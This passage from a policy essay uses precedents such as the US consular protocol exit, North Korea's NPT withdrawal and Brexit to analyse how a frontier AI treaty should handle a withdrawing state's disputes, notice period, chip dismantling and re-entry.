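A state can also keep its obligations and drop only the procedure for interpreting them. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires police to tell arrested foreigners that they may contact their consulate. A separate optional protocol lets its parties sue each other at the International Court of Justice over the convention's meaning. The United States used the protocol to sue Iran after the 1979 seizure of its embassy in Tehran. On 7 March 2005, a year after losing Mexico's case about Medellín and other prisoners, the United States withdrew from the protocol but not from the convention.

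American police still have the same duty to tell Mexican suspects that they can contact their consulate. If American and Mexican officials now disagree about how soon after an arrest the police must do this, Mexico can complain through diplomats but can't take the question to the Court under the protocol. Article 70 is little help, because the duty never ended. The protocol contains no exit clause, so lawyers could question whether the United States was entitled to leave it without notice.

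Mexico still had one way to return to the Court, whose Statute lets either side ask what an earlier judgment means. That right doesn't depend on the treaty under which the case began. In June 2008, with Medellín's execution approaching, Mexico asked the Court to interpret its 2004 judgment. The Court ordered the United States to prevent the execution while it considered the request, but Texas executed him. In January 2009 the Court found that the United States had breached that order. It declined to interpret the judgment because Mexico was asking how American law should give effect to it, which the judgment had not decided.

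The United States did the same in October 2018, when it withdrew from a similar protocol on diplomatic relations. Palestine had just used that protocol to sue the United States over moving its embassy to Jerusalem.

Withdrawing only from a treaty's dispute procedure may be more tempting than leaving the treaty altogether. The state keeps the treaty's benefits, such as protection for its citizens abroad, and can still claim to respect the rules. The other parties have less reason to retaliate than they would after a full withdrawal, although they can no longer use the procedure to challenge that state's reading of the text.

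### Who could still ask?

| Exit | Who can still ask, or sue | About what | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, general EU law | British courts, only for questions sent before the transition ended | Any EU law in the case | Until the Court answers |
| Britain, citizens' rights | Any British court, but none has to | Part Two of the withdrawal agreement | Cases begun by the end of 2028, or early 2028 for residence applications |
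| Britain, Northern Ireland | British courts; courts of last instance usually must | EU rules on goods and related trade, but not Article 2 on rights | While the trade rules apply |
| Britain, EU budget | British courts; courts of last instance usually must | Certain budget rules | No fixed end |
| Britain, arbitration | Arbitrators, who must ask | EU law that matters to the dispute | No fixed end |
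| Britain, courts in EU countries | Any court of a member state | The withdrawal agreement, and EU law in older disputes | No fixed end |
| Colombia, Pact of Bogotá | Other parties to the Pact | Disputes the Pact covered | New cases for one year after notice; filed cases until judgment |
| Russia, human rights convention | Individuals and other states | Events up to 16 September 2022 | No fixed end, but normal filing deadlines apply |
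| Venezuela, Andean Community | No Venezuelan court | Nothing | Access ended on the day of notice |
| United States, consular protocol | Mexico, as a party to the earlier case | The meaning of the 2004 judgment, but not new disputes under the protocol | No fixed end |

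## What should a frontier AI treaty provide for a state that leaves?

A frontier AI treaty should let its answering body resolve every dispute about a state's time as a party, even after the state leaves, and it should name the body that decides when the state has left. Neither published proposal does so. Scher and colleagues require a year's notice and make the departing state give up its large chip clusters, but only parties can use their dispute article. Finke recommends four months' notice and excludes disputes over whether a withdrawal is valid from the scope of his paper.

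### Twelve months or four?

Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets a party withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The withdrawing state must give the technical body 12 months' notice and spend that year helping inspectors certify that it won't be able to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, along with advanced chip-making equipment, to a place the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them. The earlier draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has almost the same terms.

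The year's notice gives inspectors time to do this work. Scher and colleagues worry that if one country leaves to race for superintelligence, others will follow. They say their conditions go beyond anything they readily found in past treaties. They also suggest stronger measures that they left out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters.

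The withdrawal terms seem designed for smaller countries. If the United States or China gave notice, it would still sit on the Executive Council for the full year of the notice period. Most Council decisions need consensus, so the departing state could probably veto every proposed destination for its chips. It would then have to disable them or keep arguing about them until the year ended.

Finke is more worried about a country that never signed. In his scenario, an outsider that has been well behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The parties need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but the fastest any frontier data centre has been built is about four months, so he recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. If no outsider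 could catch up, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

These two arguments conflict over the number of months and over whether the parties can stop an outsider from developing AI. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that left to stay ahead of an outsider would first have to surrender the chips it needed. Instead of racing the outsider, the parties are supposed to stop it with sanctions and, as a last resort, force. Finke assumes that the parties may be unable to halt anyone's AI development.

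He supports his figure with data from Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*. Four months falls at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in the 86 agreements they studied, so most of those agreements made states wait longer. Later work by Koremenos also points towards a longer period. She found that treaties with enforcement problems, where a party can gain by cheating while the others comply, are more likely to have long notice periods, as Helfer (2019) reports in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*. A limit on AI training has a severe enforcement problem. However, the data only show which notice periods negotiators chose, and those may not be the ones that worked.

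A long notice period is usually meant to prevent a state from leaving suddenly for short-term advantage. According to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), the right to leave also works as insurance, because a government is more willing to join if it can get out when circumstances change. That counts against Finke's idea of no exit clause. In a larger sample described by Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, 70 per cent of agreements had a withdrawal clause, and only 13 had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date.

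Omitting the withdrawal clause would not prevent disputes about withdrawal either. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state could still try to show that the parties had intended to allow withdrawal or that the treaty's nature implied it. Article 62 allows withdrawal after some fundamental and unforeseen changes of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider catching up might qualify. The terms of both articles are much vaguer than "four months".

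The construction argument also depends on how high the limit is. Finke assumes a limit close to what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, an outsider would need far less hardware. At half their peak speed, 1,000 H100s would reach that figure in about 23 days, and they could probably fit into an existing building. Even four months might then be too slow. Finke accepts that a smaller facility would shorten the time, but this suggests that a notice period is a poor defence against an outsider.

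An *escape clause*, which lets parties set aside an obligation for a while without leaving the treaty, would fit his scenario better. About 19 per cent of the agreements in Koremenos's larger sample have one. The parties could raise the training limit together if an outsider caught up, and inspectors would stay in the data centres. With an escape clause available, 12 months seems the better notice period for a full exit. But if both great powers had to approve the escape, each could stop the other from responding to a threat, so some governments would still insist on a faster exit.

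### North Korea and the missing day

The phrase "extraordinary events" comes from older arms control treaties, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars most of its parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. ESIL's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* quotes the NPT's exit clause in full. A party may leave if "it decides" that such events have jeopardized its supreme interests, which makes the clause self-judging. The party must still give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and identify those events.

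North Korea first gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found discrepancies in its account of its nuclear material and wanted samples from two waste sites. The agency invoked its power to make "special inspections" for the first time (International Peace Institute, 2010). North Korea refused and announced its withdrawal, citing a military exercise that it considered threatening and the inspectors' alleged lack of objectivity (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005). One day before the three-month notice period ended, after talks with the United States, it agreed to "suspend" the withdrawal.

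On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after all, effective the next day. By its count, it had used up all but one day of its notice period ten years earlier. PBS (2003) reported that North Korea said it was acting in self-defence against the United States and did not intend to make nuclear weapons.

Whether North Korea's one day of notice in 2003 was enough depends on whether it had revoked its 1993 notice of withdrawal or only suspended it. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect but does not mention suspending one. If North Korea had revoked its notice, it had to give a new one and could not leave before 10 April 2003. If it had only suspended the notice, one day of the notice period remained. The word "suspend" favours North Korea's reading, but the purpose of the notice period counts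 heavily against it. Bunn and Rhinelander explain in *NPT Withdrawal* that the three months were meant to give the Security Council time to deal with a dangerous withdrawal, and North Korea's reading gave the Council only one day.

When 10 April came, China and Russia blocked an American-led attempt to agree a Security Council statement, according to Disarmament Diplomacy. Japan said North Korea was still bound because it had not followed the proper procedure, VOA reported. The treaty's depositaries, the governments that keep its official records, issued no statement on North Korea's one-day argument, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*. The NPT has no dispute clause, so no court could take the case without North Korea's consent. The United States still considers North Korea in violation of the treaty.

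North Korea's agreement with the IAEA was to remain in force only while North Korea was a party to the NPT, as ASIL's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* points out. So the inspectors' legal right to return depended on whether North Korea was still a party, which nobody had the authority to decide. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, which it could do in either case.

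A tribunal could have ruled on when North Korea's withdrawal took effect, though this would not have stopped its weapons programme. The tribunal would not have had to second-guess the country's fears about its security, because the withdrawal clause leaves only the reasons for leaving to the departing state. An AI treaty could likewise let each government judge its own supreme interests and have the panel decide whether the notice was valid and when it took effect. The treaty should also let a state cancel its notice but not pause it, and require a full new notice period for any later withdrawal.

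The draft by Scher and colleagues omits the NPT's requirement that a departing state give reasons, and it has the state notify only the technical body. Both choices seem unwise. If country B says it is leaving because the panel ruled that generated data counts as training, the other parties at least know what they would have to negotiate. The panel should not decide whether its own ruling was an "extraordinary event".

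### Would the answer arrive in time?

Suppose B gives notice on 1 January, and on the same day the judge in country A refers the question about data generation. The table shows when she would get an answer if the referral took as long as it does under some existing procedures.

| If the answer takes as long as | Months | With 4 months' notice | With 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30-day panel proposed for the invented case | 1 | 3 months before B leaves | 11 months before |
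| An expedited EU reference in 2025 | 7.4 | 3.4 months after B leaves | 4.6 months before |
| A recent EFTA Court opinion | about 8 | About 4 months after | About 4 months before |
| An average EU reference in 2025 | 16.9 | 12.9 months after | 4.9 months after |
| The International Court of Justice's opinion on the right to strike | 30 | 26 months after B leaves | 18 months after B leaves |

An answer that took the average EU time would arrive after B had left under either proposal. With four months' notice, B would leave on 1 May and the answer would come near the end of May the following year. Between those dates, the developer's 1,000 H100s could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, 17 times the limit. With 12 months' notice, B would leave just under five months before the answer. If B has kept the chips, they could still perform about six times the limit in that time.

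B's government could also exploit the delay by announcing its withdrawal as soon as a court referred an awkward question, so that B left before the answer came. If the answer took as long as the EU average, the judge would have to refer the question almost five months before B gave 12 months' notice, or almost 13 months before it gave four months' notice, to get the answer by B's last day. She can hardly know that far ahead that B will leave.

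A fast panel therefore matters more than a long notice period for answering questions about what the treaty means. A panel that met its 30-day deadline could answer within either notice period. The extra eight months would mainly help the inspectors, who have to find and remove the chips.

### Questions during the notice period

B's courts and regulators should be able to refer questions until the day B leaves. The treaty binds B throughout the notice period, which is when its conduct will attract the most suspicion. The questions may also concern the exit itself. South Africa gave notice in 2016 that it was leaving the International Criminal Court, but a South African court held that the government had needed parliament's approval, and the government revoked the notice in March 2017. A judge in a similar case under an AI treaty might need to know whether the treaty allows a state to revoke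 its notice, as the Scottish judges did in *Wightman*.

The other parties could object that B has rejected the treaty and is now using its panel to delay. That is a fair worry about the dismantling. Suppose inspectors want to disable a machine that prints both phone chips and AI chips, and B's regulator asks the panel whether it counts as "advanced computer chip manufacturing equipment". A dozen such questions could use up the year. But without a ruling, A would accuse B of keeping a chip factory, B would deny it, and the dispute would still be unresolved when B left. The treaty could avoid most of the delay by having inspectors seal the disputed machine while the panel decides, since a seal, unlike permanent disablement, can be reversed.

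B should not be able to leave the panel while staying in the treaty. The United States did something similar when it withdrew from the protocol on consular disputes but stayed in the consular convention. Under the Paris Agreement, a state that leaves the UN's framework convention on climate change automatically leaves the agreement too. An AI treaty could similarly treat a refusal to accept the panel as notice of withdrawal from the whole treaty.

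### Questions still pending on the last day

The panel should also finish any case it has received by B's last day, as the Court of Justice did for British courts. With a 30-day deadline, this would extend B's access by a month at most. That seems little reward for leaving, since the panel could just as easily decide against B.

B's law may be a bigger obstacle. If B's parliament repeals the statute that implements the treaty, B's judges may be unable to use the answer. The treaty should oblige B to keep the necessary law in force for pending cases. If B ignores that duty, the other parties will still have an authoritative reading of the rule and will know whether B's regulator had been applying it correctly.

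Drafters could instead keep B in the treaty until the panel has answered. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons offers a precedent, because a state that is fighting a war when its notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. But under such a rule, B's rivals could keep referring new questions to the panel to stop B leaving. A government treated like that would probably leave anyway and ignore the treaty, so it seems better to let B leave on the announced date and have the panel finish the pending cases afterwards.

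### Earlier conduct and unfinished dismantling

Some accusations will surface only after B has left. If B's developer completed the disputed run in March, during the notice period, A may not find out until the following year. The panel therefore needs to keep jurisdiction over what B did while it was a party.

Investment treaties go much further. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, continues to cover existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws (Huikuri 2023). Helfer points to claims that investors brought against Venezuela after it gave notice that it was leaving the main convention on investment arbitration. These rules exist because a company can't easily move a power station when the government changes its mind. The other parties to an AI treaty would similarly have given up training runs, relying on B's promise. Twenty years would be excessive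 for a dispute about chip logs, but five years might be reasonable if B also had to preserve the logs for that long.

This option burdens the departing state, so the charge that it rewards exit makes little sense. A more serious objection is that a government will hesitate to join a treaty whose panel can pursue it for years after it leaves. B may also ignore the ruling, as Russia has ignored judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The panel should let B submit arguments and keep any members B appointed until the old cases are over, so that B finds it harder to dismiss the ruling as its rivals' opinion.

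The treaty should state expressly whether the duty to dismantle outlasts withdrawal. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the departing state must remove its clusters during the 12-month notice period. Suppose B has removed only half of them when the year ends. B could argue that it may keep the rest because the treaty no longer binds it. A would reply that B broke the treaty by missing the deadline and must still put this right. A has the better argument under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, but the drafters could settle the point by providing that the duty continues until B has carried it out. The panel would then decide what the duty covered, and inspectors would report whether B had met it.

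### A hearing before sanctions or force

The draft still allows Protective Actions, including military strikes, against B after it leaves. The state that acts must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. B has no right to reply at any stage, and it cannot complain to the Council that a party has misused these actions, because only a "Party" can do so.

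The draft is also unclear about what B would have to do to become a target. Article XII allows action against anyone, party or not, who works towards superintelligence "in violation of" certain articles. B could object that it can't violate a treaty it has left. For a former party, Article XV omits those words and requires only credible evidence of activities "aimed at" developing or deploying superintelligence. A might try to prove that aim with the presumption in Article II.

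So if B's developer repeated the run of 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after B left, the old dispute over generated data could affect whether A felt entitled to bomb a data centre. B would say that the run used only 6 × 10²³ FLOP and would have been legal even for a party to the treaty. An agreement among the remaining parties can't by itself make it lawful to attack a state outside the treaty, so A would also have to rely on the UN Charter. Its claim to self-defence would look weak if the run was below the limit.

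The objection that access rewards exit is strongest in this case, because B would be free of the limit but would keep one of the protections that parties have. B could also use the time a hearing takes to finish the run, since a large cluster can reach the limit within days.

Even so, a mistaken strike could start a war between countries with nuclear weapons, and the other parties have as much reason as B to avoid one. The UN Charter requires the Security Council to invite a state that isn't a UN member to join, without a vote, its discussions of any dispute to which that state is a party. An AI treaty could give B the same right before the Executive Council if B paused the run and let inspectors confirm the pause. If B refused, the parties would not have to wait. The panel could give a quick advisory opinion on the disputed words. The parties might still act against its advice, but they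 would have to explain why.

For sanctions, the hearing should come first in every case, because a few days' delay costs the other parties little.

### If the state wants to come back

States that leave an organisation sometimes return. The United States, for example, left the Paris Agreement, rejoined soon afterwards and later gave notice of withdrawal again. Good Authority notes that the departing state or the remaining members often specify minimum conditions for a return.

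Suppose that during B's absence the panel rules that rejected samples count towards the training limit. The ruling should not bind B while it is outside the treaty. But if B rejoins, it should have to accept the treaty as the panel has interpreted it. Otherwise B could escape an unwelcome interpretation by leaving for a year, and the parties would again apply the same words differently.

B could fairly complain that the panel ruled in its absence without hearing its arguments. When B applies to return, it should be able to ask the panel to reconsider such a ruling, though the existing reading would stand in the meantime. It should also be able to ask what it would have to change before rejoining, such as how its regulator counts chips. This gives B some access to the panel before it has resumed any obligations, but that access helps bring B back under the limit.

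The treaty would also need a rule for models that B trained above the limit while it was outside the treaty. If B could keep using them after it returned, any government could leave, train one very large model and rejoin. To rejoin, B should have to hand over or delete those models' parameters, although inspectors would find it very hard to confirm that no copies remained.
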